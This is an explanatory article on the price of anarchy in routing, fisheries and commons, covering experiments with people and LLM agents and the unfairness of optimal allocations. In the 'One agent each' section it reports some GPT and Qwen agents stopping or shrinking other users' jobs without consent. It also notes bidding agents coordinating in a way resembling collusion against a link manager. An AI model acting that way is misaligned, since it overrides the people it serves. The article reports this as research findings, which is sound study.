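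Interia also reports that the average trip took about 0.7% less time, or 13 seconds on a half-hour drive. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, gives the same figure for cars in the congested areas. Roepel's reading fits the other results better, because a 0.35% rise in speed would cut travel time by only about 0.35%.

The effect on emissions is extrapolated from the change in fuel consumption. Arora and Kreidieh estimate the potential saving at thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year, while Roepel gives about 1,000 tons per city.

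Arora and Kreidieh don't report how much time the diverted drivers lost, only that the alternative routes had similar travel times. Interia gives an example from San Francisco, where the app sent some drivers from the US 101 motorway to Interstate 280. Those who stayed on US 101 saved tens of seconds, and those who moved lost almost no time.

The theory predicts this for a small step away from an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the routes in use take equally long, so the first drivers to move lose nothing, while everyone who stays has a slightly quicker trip. Suppose 5,400 vehicles an hour use the direct road, the bypass takes just as long, and an app moves 2% of them to the bypass. The drivers who are moved lose about 2 seconds each, and those who stay save about 46 seconds each.

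The step captures only about a seventh of what the planner could save on these roads. At the optimum, nearly a third of the drivers take the bypass, and their trips are 8 minutes longer than those on the direct road, so no app could describe the two routes as similar. The experiment therefore shows that traffic can be moved in the right direction without making anyone's trip much longer, but not how far the ten cities are from their optimum or what living at that optimum would be like.

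A planner may get much of the gain well short of the optimum, though. On the two roads, moving only half as many drivers as the optimum requires gives about four fifths of the saving. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled central routing in which drivers gave varying weight to the common good, and similarly found that moderate weight was enough for significant savings in total travel time.

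The gains might not last. At 8,000 vehicles an hour, drivers use both roads, and each takes the same time. If an app moves 160 drivers to the bypass, the direct road gets quicker, which gives 160 other drivers a reason to switch to it from the bypass. Once they have all switched, travel times are back to what they were. The researchers switched the change on and off, so drivers who learn from experience had little chance to respond this way. They would have plenty of chance if the change were permanent. The gains would then last best where few of the other drivers had a choice of route, or where most of them also followed the app.

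### Income lost in fisheries

The World Bank (2017), in *The Sunken Billions Revisited*, estimated that the world's marine fisheries earned $83 billion less in 2012 than they could have. Their net benefit was about $3 billion, against $86 billion at the optimum, which would have required about 44% less fishing effort.

The World Bank's figures imply that fishing effort was about 1.8 times its optimal level and that the sector kept between 3% and 4% of the possible benefit. These results are similar to those of the herders' game on an open commons with very many players, where total use is twice the optimal amount and almost all of the benefit disappears. The similarity is not strong independent evidence, because the Bank's model comes from the same line of fishery economics as Gordon's and shares much of its logic.

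The estimate compares actual fishing with an optimum only if several assumptions hold. The model treats all the world's marine fisheries as one fishery with one stock of fish. This makes the calculation possible, but it averages well-run fisheries with ruined ones, so a government can't use the result to decide which of its fleets should shrink. Cutting every fishery by 44% would be a poor way to reach the optimum.

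The optimum here is the largest profit, which leaves out other benefits of fishing. When boats stop in a village with no other work, the crews lose income, but Gordon's model sets this loss to zero on the assumption that they could earn as much elsewhere. Profit also excludes the benefit to consumers of cheaper fish.

The sector would earn the $86 billion a year only once fish stocks had recovered. Fish need time to breed, so a fleet that fishes less also lands less at first. If a government cut fishing effort today, income would initially fall, possibly for years. The $83 billion is the difference between two long-run situations, and calculating the value of moving from one to the other would require subtracting the cost of waiting for stocks to recover.

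In 2012 the world's fisheries differed from the textbook equilibrium because governments intervened in them. Many governments limited catches, which brings a fishery closer to the optimum than open access would. Many also subsidised fuel and boats, which keeps boats at sea after fishing has become unprofitable. The $83 billion measures the distance from the optimum under all of these influences together. It is therefore not the price of anarchy, because it includes some losses caused by subsidies and leaves out losses that catch limits prevented.

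The ratio of optimal to actual benefit would be a poor measure of the gap in fisheries. The optimum is about 29 times the actual benefit, but if the fisheries had earned $1 billion instead of $3 billion, the ratio would be 86. The loss would rise only from $83 billion to $85 billion.

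## What do people and AI agents do in experiments?

In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs, so they can calculate the equilibrium and the optimum in advance and then see which one the players approach.

### People choosing routes

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007), groups of 18 people, mostly law and economics students in Bonn, chose between a main road and a side road in each of 200 rounds. The main road took 6 minutes plus 2 for every driver on it, and the side road took 12 plus 3 for every driver. Each player earned 40 points minus their travel time. At the equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 the side road, every trip takes 30 minutes, and the group earns 180 points a round. At the optimum, one more driver takes the side road and the group earns 181.

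Because the equilibrium and the optimum are so close in this game, it mainly tests whether people find an equilibrium at all. On average they did. In six sessions players learned only their own travel time, and an average of 5.98 drivers took the side road. In the other six they learned the times on both roads, and the average was 6.06. But the number on the side road kept fluctuating through the last rounds, with a standard deviation from round to round of between 1.5 and 1.9 drivers. Under the payoff formula, fluctuations of that size lower the group's total payoff by roughly 12 to 19 points a round, while the equilibrium itself is 1 point below the optimum.

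Players who switched roads more often earned less. About 44% of the players tended to leave a road after a bad trip on it. Another 14% did the opposite, presumably expecting a good trip to attract a crowd. This variety may help explain why no group fell into the two-day cycle that the theory predicts when all drivers react strongly and follow the same rule.

Braess's paradox is a harder test because its equilibrium is much worse than the optimum. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) gave 18 players a version in which a trip costs 300 at equilibrium without the shortcut and 360 with it. Players chose a route 40 times in each network, and the order of the networks made no difference. With the shortcut open, they slowly moved toward the equilibrium in which everyone uses it, although their earnings fell sharply.

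Two of the same researchers then tested a larger network in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2012). Ten groups of 18 students each played 60 rounds with two free links and 60 rounds without them. The links raise the equilibrium cost of a trip from 190 to 240 points. Each player received 290 points a round and paid for the trip out of that, so the equilibrium payoff falls from 100 to 50. Players could still have earned 100 each if everyone had ignored the links.

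With the links, payoffs averaged between 62 and 67 in the first ten rounds and about 55 in the last ten. Without the links, the same people averaged between 91 and 95 in the last ten rounds. The equilibrium without the links is also the optimum, so the 5 to 9 points by which players fell short of it were lost to imperfect coordination. Most of the remaining loss with the links came from each player choosing the route that was best for them.

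After each round, players in half of the groups saw everybody's choices and payoffs, while the rest saw only what had happened on their own route. The better-informed groups learned to use the harmful links faster and earned less. Players could not talk to each other, and some kept returning to the old routes even in the last rounds. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that they may have been trying to get the others to follow.

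### People sharing a commons

Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) began testing in the laboratory whether users of a common resource compete away its surplus, as Gordon's theory of the fishery predicts. In the usual design, eight people divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, and each token in the shared one earns less as the group invests more. This is the herders' game, and at equilibrium the eight players get 40% of the largest possible surplus. In some of these experiments, players could talk to each other.

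Without communication, groups did about as badly as the equilibrium predicts, and worse than predicted when each player had more tokens to invest. As on the two roads, the theory matched the group total better than it matched any one player's choices.

Some groups lost more than self-interest requires. In the experiment in *Rent Dissipation and Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, heavy use could destroy the resource. When the equilibrium carried a real risk of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, usually quickly. One version also had a second equilibrium with no risk of destruction and nearly the largest possible surplus. Groups did not settle on it, even though no one could have gained by changing only their own use once the group was there.

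In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner challenged the common assumption that people can't commit to restraint without outside enforcement. They compared groups that could talk, groups whose members could pay to fine one another, and groups that could do both. Talking before every round raised returns greatly, even when players had no way to enforce their agreements. Groups with few tokens quickly reached nearly 100% of the best possible return, and groups with many tokens reached about 60%. Standard theory predicts that talk will have no effect, because each player still gains by breaking the agreement. Fines without talk helped much less, because players spent much of the gain on imposing and paying them. The groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best.

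These players were students in sessions of an hour or two, and they may behave differently from people who depend on shared resources for a living. Experimenters have since repeated the basic design with villagers in remote parts of Colombia who do, and got the same main results.

Rules imposed from outside also cut use. Ambec, Garapin and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing regulations to protect the commons*, tested an access fee combined with a subsidy, quotas that users could sell, and quotas they couldn't. In theory, each of these lowers use to the same target without hurting any user. In the laboratory, all three lowered use equally well, though with more variation under the fee, but none of them made every user better off.

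### Taking turns

Two people can learn to take turns, which eighteen strangers find very hard. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had 24 pairs choose between a motorway and a side road at least 300 times. If both took the motorway, each got 0 points. If only one did, that player got 300 and the other lost 100. If both took the side road, each lost 200.

In a single round, the motorway gives a player more points whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it and score zero. The optimum puts one player on each road. It yields 200 points in total but leaves one player 100 points worse off than at the equilibrium. If the players swap roads in a second round, each averages 100 points a round.

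Most pairs began at the equilibrium, and 17 of the 24 eventually settled into lasting turn-taking. Starting to take turns is risky, because the player who first offers to take the side road loses 100 points and gets nothing back unless the other returns the favour. Many early exchanges broke down for this reason.

Once turn-taking is under way, self-interest can sustain it. A player who is due on the side road can gain 100 points by staying on the motorway, but if the other player responds by staying there too, the cheat loses the 300 points due in the next round. According to the folk theorem in game theory, when players meet repeatedly, outcomes that are better for everyone than the single-round equilibrium can also be equilibria, because each player can punish the other for deviating. But not everyone punishes. In one pair, a player stopped alternating for a while to make extra money,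 and the other kept alternating.

The seven pairs that failed mostly included someone who rarely changed roads. Helbing and colleagues argue that players usually find the alternating pattern by chance. By their formula, if each player switches roads in one round out of five, a pair should make a successful swap about once in 50 rounds, while four players would need about 1,700. Larger groups also found it harder in their experiments, but partly because the players had to discover the idea of alternating. When two pairs that had already learned to alternate were combined in a four-person game, they cooperated quickly every time.

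The experimenters had also told the players that everyone could average 100 points with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". This hint made players switch 75% more often than control groups did. People who commute alone get no such hint, and they don't face the same single opponent every morning.

### AI agents in textbook games

In the experiments that follow, an AI agent is a language model that makes choices or operates software on someone's behalf. Experimenters can give such agents identical information and run the same game many times, and the agents can play the games in this literature almost exactly as textbooks describe them.

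Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play the Kelly mechanism, in which players bid for shares of a link, and a production game with the same payoffs as the herders' game. When each agent was given its payoff formula and told to maximise its payoff in the current round, play converged to the equilibrium. When told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds, the agents changed their choices only slowly, and their final choices depended on their initial ones.

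In a third set of instructions, the agents were told that if all bidders lower their bids by the same factor, everyone keeps the same share and pays less. They were also advised to signal with a low bid and to punish anyone who took advantage. Two agents then came close to the largest possible combined payoff. For example, if the whole link is worth 2 to each of them, each bids 0.5 at the equilibrium and is left with 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each is left with 0.9.

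Yao and colleagues call the low-bid outcome the social optimum, but their total leaves out the link's manager, who receives the bids. When two bidders valued the link equally, any gain to the agents was an equal loss to the manager, which in an auction would be considered collusion. In the production game, holding back does bring the players a real gain, as it does for herders. With more than two agents, play approached the best joint outcome only when the agents could see one another's individual choices.

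In a commons that regrows, AI agents did worse than self-interest predicts. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model the role of households that produce some electricity by day and need more than that at night. Each household had its own battery and could also draw on a shared reserve, which regrows like a fish stock, fastest when half full. Each agent was told to keep its own supply going for as long as possible and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce its future capacity, but was not asked to protect it. The agents could not communicate.

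Together the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve could refill by at least that much each round, agents using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all kept it healthy. When it could refill by at most about 9, they emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by switching off some of their flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. The agents bore most of the consequences themselves, since more than nine tenths of the emergency power they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the runs.

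Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated how a planner and self-interested households would act. If a household values each round at 95% of the one before, the reserve stays healthy in both cases. At 90%, the planner still keeps it healthy, but self-interested households drain it about as badly as the models did. The agents therefore behaved like impatient players, though the experiment does not show whether the cause was impatience, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate. More reasoning before each choice cut the average shortfall of Google's model from 46% to 10% of the reserve level at which regrowth is fastest, but did not help the other two models.

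Self-interest alone therefore did not force the loss on patient players. However, the calculation produced one approximate equilibrium, among households that follow fixed proportions, and the price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium. Patient players might still drain the reserve in another equilibrium.

### When every agent makes the same choice

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used a simpler game, in which agents sent jobs to two computer servers. In the most relevant test, nine agents had one job each and one round left. The larger server could finish six jobs and the smaller one two. The larger server had just recovered from a failure. An out-of-date status report did not yet show the recovery, but the experimenters gave every agent a record of a job that had succeeded there.

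Given that record, four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all their jobs to the larger server. Six jobs succeeded, three failed, and the smaller server went unused. This is not an equilibrium, because when all nine choose the larger server, each has a 6 in 9 chance of success, and any one of them could guarantee success by switching to the smaller server.

If seven agents choose the larger server and two the smaller, nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. It is also optimal, with eight jobs getting through. But agents who all choose at random with the same probability can't count on reaching it. When they choose this way in equilibrium, each picks the larger server 81% of the time, and on average 7.29 jobs get through. Self-interest would then reduce the total by about 0.7 of a job, but the agents fell 2 jobs short of the optimum.

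Ezaki and colleagues initially didn't tell the agents how many others remained. When they did, every copy of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, still chose the larger server, so not knowing how crowded the server was doesn't seem to explain the choice.

Some models did better when agents had a reason to choose differently from one another. The experimenters gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. When the nine agents had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, finished 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 6 without numbers and 5.12 when all nine had the same number. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also rose to 7.25, from between 5 and 5.5. Across all the groups, about the same share of agents chose each server whether the numbers within a group were identical or different, so the gain came from agents in the same group choosing different servers.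 Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing the larger server regardless of the numbers.

In another test, both servers worked throughout and 16 agents could see how many jobs each server had received in the previous round. All 16 went to the larger server. It turned away ten jobs, and those ten agents all went to the smaller server. The eight still waiting then all went back to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups. The agents overshot as drivers do in the two-day traffic cycle, and copies of one model are much more like drivers who all follow the same rule than Selten's students were. The jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see the counts.

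Agents lost nothing by all crowding onto the larger server when six jobs were waiting instead of nine, or when there was one more round to go, because the server could handle the work in time.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

In real requests, agents aren't given a payoff formula. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent acting for all users with a team in which each user has their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers want jobs run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text providers use to measure language model usage. The budget can't cover every job, and the agents have to work out from their users' messages which jobs matter most. Each score is the value of the finished work as a share of the value of the best possible plan, averaged over 25 scenarios.

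| | One agent for all users | One agent each, able to send messages | One agent each, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The table's comparison of a single agent with a team is a poor measure of the price of anarchy, because the single agent is a poor stand-in for the optimum and the team does not look like an equilibrium. The single agent had nobody to compete with, but it still missed 36% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 68% with Sonnet 5. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and an agent that never submits a job is not putting its own user first. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on work that nobody finished.

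Some behaviour looked like rivalry. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent 4 to 7 times a night on average, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because an agent was at least making choices about the budget.

The remedies are the best evidence that much of the loss came from poor coordination. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions the lead controlled all the jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size. With 4 or 8 users, a team whose lead was told to rank jobs by value also beat the single agent, but with 16 it did not. Advice doesn't change anyone's payoff, so if the agents had been refusing to compromise their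 own users' interests, an adviser should have made little difference unless it persuaded them to give way.

Instructions alone were sometimes enough for teams to do well. In a second setting, four programmers' agents had to get fixes into a software release before a deadline. The teams achieved about 80% of the best plan's value, while a single agent achieved more than 90%. The teams reached 97% when the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead announced which fix to drop. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead. In a third setting, patients' agents competed for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 teams got 71% of cases right, and 95% after the experimenters told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on news from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. A single agent got 84% right without these instructions and might have improved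 with them.

Messages between agents did not reliably help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't write to one another and relied on the shared patient notes. In a fourth setting, agents filled a shared food order or booked a trip together. They nearly always sent one user's special request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only about half to two thirds of cases. When the experimenters reran the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 46% succeeded, compared with 73% when a check made the agent read its messages before paying.

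Even a well-coordinated team would have had to choose between users. In one of the token-budget scenarios, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens' worth of work from a budget of 100 million. Paliskara and colleagues made fairness conflict with finishing the most valuable jobs in these scenarios, so the plan with the highest total does not serve all users equally. They measured evenness with an index that is 1 when all four users get equal results and 0.25 when one user gets everything, and they plotted that plan's index next to the agents' results for comparison. Opus 5 spread its results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did.

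## Why does the optimum leave some players with so little?

When four researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs, the plan with the highest total value served them unequally. Optimal allocations are often unequal for two reasons. First, a total stays the same however the players divide it, so a planner who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer an even division. Second, when players differ in what they can do with a resource, or routes differ in how easily they clog, the largest total usually requires an uneven division.

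### What a total leaves open

Suppose one allocation gives two players 10 and 0, and another gives them 5 each. Both total 10, so the sum ranks them equally. *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin's textbook chapter on ways of ranking outcomes, places the sum in a family of rules that raise each player's benefit to some power before adding. With a power of 2, the uneven allocation scores higher, 100 to 50. With a power of 1/2, the even one scores higher, about 4.5 to 3.2. The plain sum uses a power of 1, the boundary between rules that favour concentration and rules that favour spreading.

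The two herders from the earlier example, with a = 12, have the same kind of tie. Their pasture yields the most, a total of 36, when it carries 6 animals worth 6 each. The total is the same whether the herders keep 3 animals each and get 18 each, or one keeps all 6 and gets 36 while the other gets nothing, so both divisions are system optima.

The sum also takes no account of how well off the players already are. Suppose half of Pigou's drivers have spent an hour on a ferry before they reach the two roads. If the planner gives them the narrow road, they travel for 1.5 hours in all and the other drivers for 1 hour. If the planner gives them the wide road, they travel for 2 hours and the others for half an hour. The total is the same. According to Moulin, the sum is the only collective measure whose ranking of outcomes never depends on the players' starting points. A planner who uses it doesn't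 need to know who came by ferry, but will make up for an earlier disadvantage only by accident.

On longer journeys, the same traffic on every road can be fair or unfair, depending on which drivers take which roads. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, put two copies of Pigou's roads one after the other. At the optimum, half of the drivers take the narrow road in each copy. If the same half takes it both times, those drivers travel for 1 hour and everyone else for 2, but if the two halves swap roads in the second copy, everyone travels for 1.5 hours.

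*Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2007) shows that finding such an even assignment can be hard. Suppose a journey has several stages, each with its own value of q. In each stage the wide road takes q hours and the narrow one takes qx hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. At the optimum, half of the drivers take each road in every stage. Everyone's journey can take equally long only if the planner can split the values of q into two groups with equal sums. If the values are 1, 2 and 3, half of the drivers can take the narrow road in the 3-hour stage while the other half take it in the two shorter stages. No equal split exists if the values are 2, 2 and 3. When there are many stages, it is NP-hard to tell whether one exists.

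### Equal returns, unequal shares

When players differ, an even division may no longer be among the optima. At the optimum, every player who has some of a resource gains the same amount from a little more of it, just as routes in use have equal marginal costs. Otherwise the planner could raise the total by moving some of the resource to a player who would gain more from it. This condition does not require players to have equal shares or equal benefits.

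Suppose two players share a communication link of size 1. A player with a share s gets a benefit of w√s, where w measures how productive the player is. A little more capacity is worth

w / (2√s)

per unit, which falls as the share grows. This return is the same for both players when √s is proportional to w, so the shares are proportional to w². A player who is half as productive as the other gets a quarter as much capacity, or 20% of the link against 80%. The weaker player's benefit is also a quarter of the other's, because both w and √s are half as large. With equal shares it would have been half. The optimum turns a twofold difference in productivity into a fourfold difference in benefit.

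In *Optimality Conditions for Distributive Justice*, Hooker works out the general case, in which a player with productivity w gets a benefit of w · sᵖ from a share s. The optimal shares are then proportional to w^(1/(1−p)). The table shows the result when one of two players is half as productive as the other.

| Power p | Share of the less productive player |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 33% |
| 1/4 | 28% |
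| 1/2 | 20% |
| 3/4 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0% |

In every row, the weaker player gets the same share of the total benefit as of the resource. When the power p is low, returns diminish quickly, which limits how much the more productive player can use. But even in the most equal case, the weaker player gets only a third, which is their share of the two players' combined productivity. When p is 1, returns don't diminish, so every unit is worth more to the more productive player, who gets everything.

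These shares also depend heavily on what the planner believes. In the square-root example, the less productive player could raise their share from 20% to 50% by convincing the planner that both players are equally productive. Moulin notes that players always gain by overstating their benefits to a planner who maximises the sum of benefits.

The economist Amartya Sen (1979) makes this point about income in *Equality of What?*, where he imagines a disabled person who gets half as much well-being from any given income as somebody else does. A planner who wants the most well-being in total gives the disabled person less money. That person is then worse off both because they get less well-being from the same income and because they have a lower income.

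Sen notes that the optimum need not give less to people who are badly off. A badly off person can still gain more than others from extra money, for instance if it would buy a wheelchair, and the planner then gives that person more. The planner's choice depends on how much good the next pound would do, which can be high or low for people who are badly off. If everyone gets the same well-being from the same income, and returns diminish, then equal returns mean equal incomes. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the planner reaches equality without aiming at it.

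### When one player gets nothing

On a shared pasture, the optimum can exclude a player altogether. Suppose the first of the two herders lives next to the pasture, while the second has to bring each animal from far away at a cost of 3. Player i now receives

xᵢ(12 − X − cᵢ),

where X is the total number of animals and the costs cᵢ are 0 and 3. At the equilibrium, each herder stops when one more animal would bring in no more than it costs them, so the first keeps x₁ = 12 − X and the second keeps x₂ = 9 − X. Adding the two equations gives X = 21 − 2X, so X = 7. The first herder keeps 5 animals and gets 25, and the second keeps 2 and gets 4, for a total of 29.

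Any animal the second herder keeps would earn 3 more if the first herder kept it, so a planner maximizing the total payoff has the first herder keep 6 animals and the second keep none. Their payoffs are then 36 and 0. Compared with the equilibrium, the first herder gains 11 and the second loses 4. On Pigou's two roads, by contrast, drivers on the slow road are no worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium.

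A small cost difference is enough to produce this outcome. If bringing each animal from far away cost only 0.01, the herders would get 18 and 17.97 by keeping 3 animals each. The planner would still give all 6 to the first herder, which would raise the total by 0.03 and leave the second herder with nothing. Sen objects to maximizing the sum because the smallest gain in the total outweighs any amount of inequality.

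The all-or-nothing result depends on the cost per animal not rising with the size of the herd. Suppose looking after x animals also takes work worth x²/2, so each further animal takes more work than the last. The planner then gives the first herder 3.6 animals and the second 0.6, for payoffs of 21.6 and 2.7. At the equilibrium the payoffs would be about 17.1 and 5.3, so moving to the optimum takes away about half of the second herder's payoff instead of all of it.

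Countries that share a fish stock face a version of the herders' problem. *Shared Fish Stocks and High Seas Issues* (Bjørndal and Munro, 2005) describes a model with two coastal states, one of which fishes more cheaply. If the states don't cooperate, they fish the stock down to the level at which the high-cost state can only break even. If they cooperate and can pay each other, the low-cost state buys the other out and does all the fishing. North Sea herring, which Norway and the European Union manage together, fits this model, since the best estimates put Norway's costs well below the EU's. But a government may find it hard to tell its ports to stop fishing, and according to Bjørndal and Munro, political considerations prevent a buy-out.

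A player can also end up with nothing despite being as productive as the others. Moulin gives the example of people in a fitness room who share one radio. Each person likes exactly one station, and everyone gets the same enjoyment from an hour of their own station. Suppose four people like jazz, three like classical music and two like the news. Jazz pleases the most people, so the optimum is to play it all day, and five of the nine people never hear what they like.

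In another of Moulin's versions, two of five listeners each like a station that nobody else likes. The other three each like two stations, and each of those stations has two fans. The two listeners with unusual tastes get nothing at the optimum, because an hour of their station serves only one person, while an hour of any other station serves two.

### A few drivers on a very slow road

Drivers in the simple models are identical, so some do badly at the optimum because of the roads they take, not because of their productivity or tastes. Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* starts from Pigou's example but makes the wide road take a little under 2 hours, say 1.8, instead of 1. The narrow road still takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it.

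At the equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road and arrives after 1 hour. At the optimum, the narrow road's marginal cost of 2x equals 1.8, so 90% of the drivers take it and arrive after 0.9 hours. The other 10% take the wide road and arrive after 1.8 hours. The average trip takes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.99 hours.

The optimum reduces total travel time by 1% by making a tenth of the drivers travel 80% longer than at the equilibrium. With 1,000 drivers, 900 save 6 minutes each and 100 lose 48 minutes each, so the planner saves the larger group 90 hours in total by adding 80 hours to the smaller group's travel.

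The first driver to move to the wide road loses 48 minutes but saves the others an hour in total. As the narrow road empties, each further driver who leaves it loses more time, and fewer drivers remain to benefit. The planner stops when the next driver would lose as much time as the others would save in total, which is 54 minutes.

As the wide road gets slower, the drivers sent along it lose more time and the total saving shrinks. If the wide road takes 1.98 hours, the planner sends 1% of the drivers along it. Their trips take almost twice as long as at the equilibrium, and total travel time falls by 0.01%. If the wide road takes more than 2 hours, the planner leaves it empty and the equilibrium is optimal.

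### Three unfairness ratios

An unfairness ratio divides the travel time of badly placed drivers by some reference time. Researchers have used different ones:

- The slowest-to-quickest ratio is the longest trip divided by the shortest trip that anyone makes between the same two places. Correa and colleagues use this ratio.
- The slowest-to-equilibrium ratio is the longest trip divided by the time that the trip would take at the equilibrium. Roughgarden uses this one.
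- The average-to-quickest ratio is the average trip divided by the shortest. Su and colleagues proposed it in January 2026.

When drivers travel between several pairs of places, each ratio is the highest value for any pair. The table gives the three ratios at the optimum of four small networks. In the first three, the narrow road takes x hours. The fourth is Braess's network with the shortcut open, though the planner leaves it empty.

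| Network | Slowest to quickest | Slowest to equilibrium | Average to quickest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide road takes 1.8 hours | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Wide road takes 1 hour (Pigou) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wide road takes 0.2 hours | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Braess's network | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The slowest-to-quickest ratio is 2 on all three pairs of roads, but drivers fare very differently on them. With the 1.8-hour road, a tenth of the drivers travel for longer than at the equilibrium so that the rest can travel for less. With the 0.2-hour road, nine tenths of the drivers take the wide road and travel for 12 minutes, as they would at the equilibrium, while the other tenth travel for 6. In Braess's network, the slowest-to-equilibrium ratio is below 1 because everyone takes 1.5 hours at the optimum and 2 at the equilibrium.

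Su and colleagues argue for the average-to-quickest ratio because a single outlier can determine the slowest-to-quickest ratio, however few drivers are on the slow route. The average-to-quickest ratio is a fair measure of how much a typical driver has to envy. But among the three pairs of roads, it is lowest, at 1.1, on the only pair where the optimum makes anybody worse off than the equilibrium does. Someone concerned about the drivers on the slow road would want the slowest-to-equilibrium ratio, because only that ratio shows their loss.

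Su and colleagues also prove that the average-to-quickest ratio is always lower than the slowest-to-quickest ratio, unless every trip between the same two places takes equally long, in which case both are 1. They show that if all drivers travel between the same two places, the slowest-to-equilibrium ratio at the optimum can't exceed the slowest-to-quickest ratio. Otherwise even the quickest trip at the optimum would take longer than the equilibrium trip, and the optimum would not have the smallest total travel time.

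### How steepness limits the inequality

There is a limit to how badly a driver can do at the optimum, and it depends on how sharply latency rises with traffic. A road's steepness is the highest ratio of its marginal cost to its latency at any level of traffic. A road with constant latency has a steepness of 1, because an extra driver delays nobody. A road with latency xᵖ has a marginal cost of (p + 1)xᵖ, so its steepness is p + 1. Adding lower-degree terms with nonnegative coefficients can't raise the steepness above p + 1, because each term's marginal cost is at most p + 1 times the term itself.

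Let γ be the highest steepness of any road in the network. At the optimum, all routes in use between two places have the same marginal cost, which we can call M. A route's travel time is never more than its marginal cost, since the marginal cost also includes the delay to other drivers. And it is never less than the marginal cost divided by γ, because that is true of every road on the route. So for every route in use,

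M/γ ≤ travel time ≤ M.

The slowest trip therefore takes at most γ times as long as the quickest, and so does the average trip, since it is no longer than the slowest.

If all drivers travel between the same two places, the quickest trip at the optimum takes no longer than the equilibrium trip. The slowest trip therefore takes at most γ times as long as the equilibrium trip, which is Roughgarden's bound. Correa and colleagues strengthened this bound by proving the limit on the ratio of the slowest trip to the quickest. That limit also holds for many origins and destinations. With one origin and one destination, they show that nobody at the optimum travels more than γ times as long as the worst-placed driver under any other division of the same traffic.

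The limit is 2 for straight-line latencies and p + 1 for polynomials of degree p with nonnegative coefficients. Neither limit can be lowered. For straight-line latencies, Pigou's roads have a slowest-to-quickest ratio of 2. Their slowest-to-equilibrium ratio approaches 2 as the wide road's time approaches 2 hours, and their average-to-quickest ratio approaches 2 as that time approaches zero. Su and colleagues proved that, for every class of latencies that includes constant ones and satisfies the usual convexity condition, the worst case for each of the three ratios is γ. The average-to-quickest ratio can come arbitrarily close to γ but never reach it.

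With degree-four travel times, the longest trip at the optimum is at most 5 times as long as the equilibrium trip. For example, a narrow road takes x⁴ hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, and a wide road always takes 4.5 hours. At equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road and the trip lasts 1 hour. At the optimum, 2.6% of drivers take the wide road and the rest arrive after 54 minutes, which cuts total travel time by about 0.6%. With a higher power, the planner can send a smaller group on a longer trip, so the ratio has no limit unless steepness is limited.

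Inequality at the optimum comes from differences in how much harm added traffic does on each route. Drivers on roads where more traffic does little harm get the long trips, and drivers on roads that would clog if more cars joined get the short ones. Steepness alone doesn't cause inequality. If every road has latency a · xᵖ with the same p, the equilibrium is also the optimum, so all routes in use between two places take equally long, however large p is.

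The limit also explains why drivers do better than the second herder. A planner sends a driver along a slow route only if the quick route's marginal cost is at least as high as the slow route's. The quick route's marginal cost is at most γ times its travel time, so the slow trip takes at most γ times as long as the quick one. The planner has to give every driver a trip, but can leave a herder with no animals.

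On ordinary roads the ratios should be well below 5. The planners' usual formula adds a fixed part to a part that grows with the fourth power of traffic, and the fixed part lowers the steepness. Marginal cost is about 1.5 times latency on a road at capacity, and it reaches 3.8 times latency only when traffic is twice the capacity. The proof depends only on the steepness at the traffic levels that occur at the optimum, so a planner can calculate a tighter limit for a particular network.

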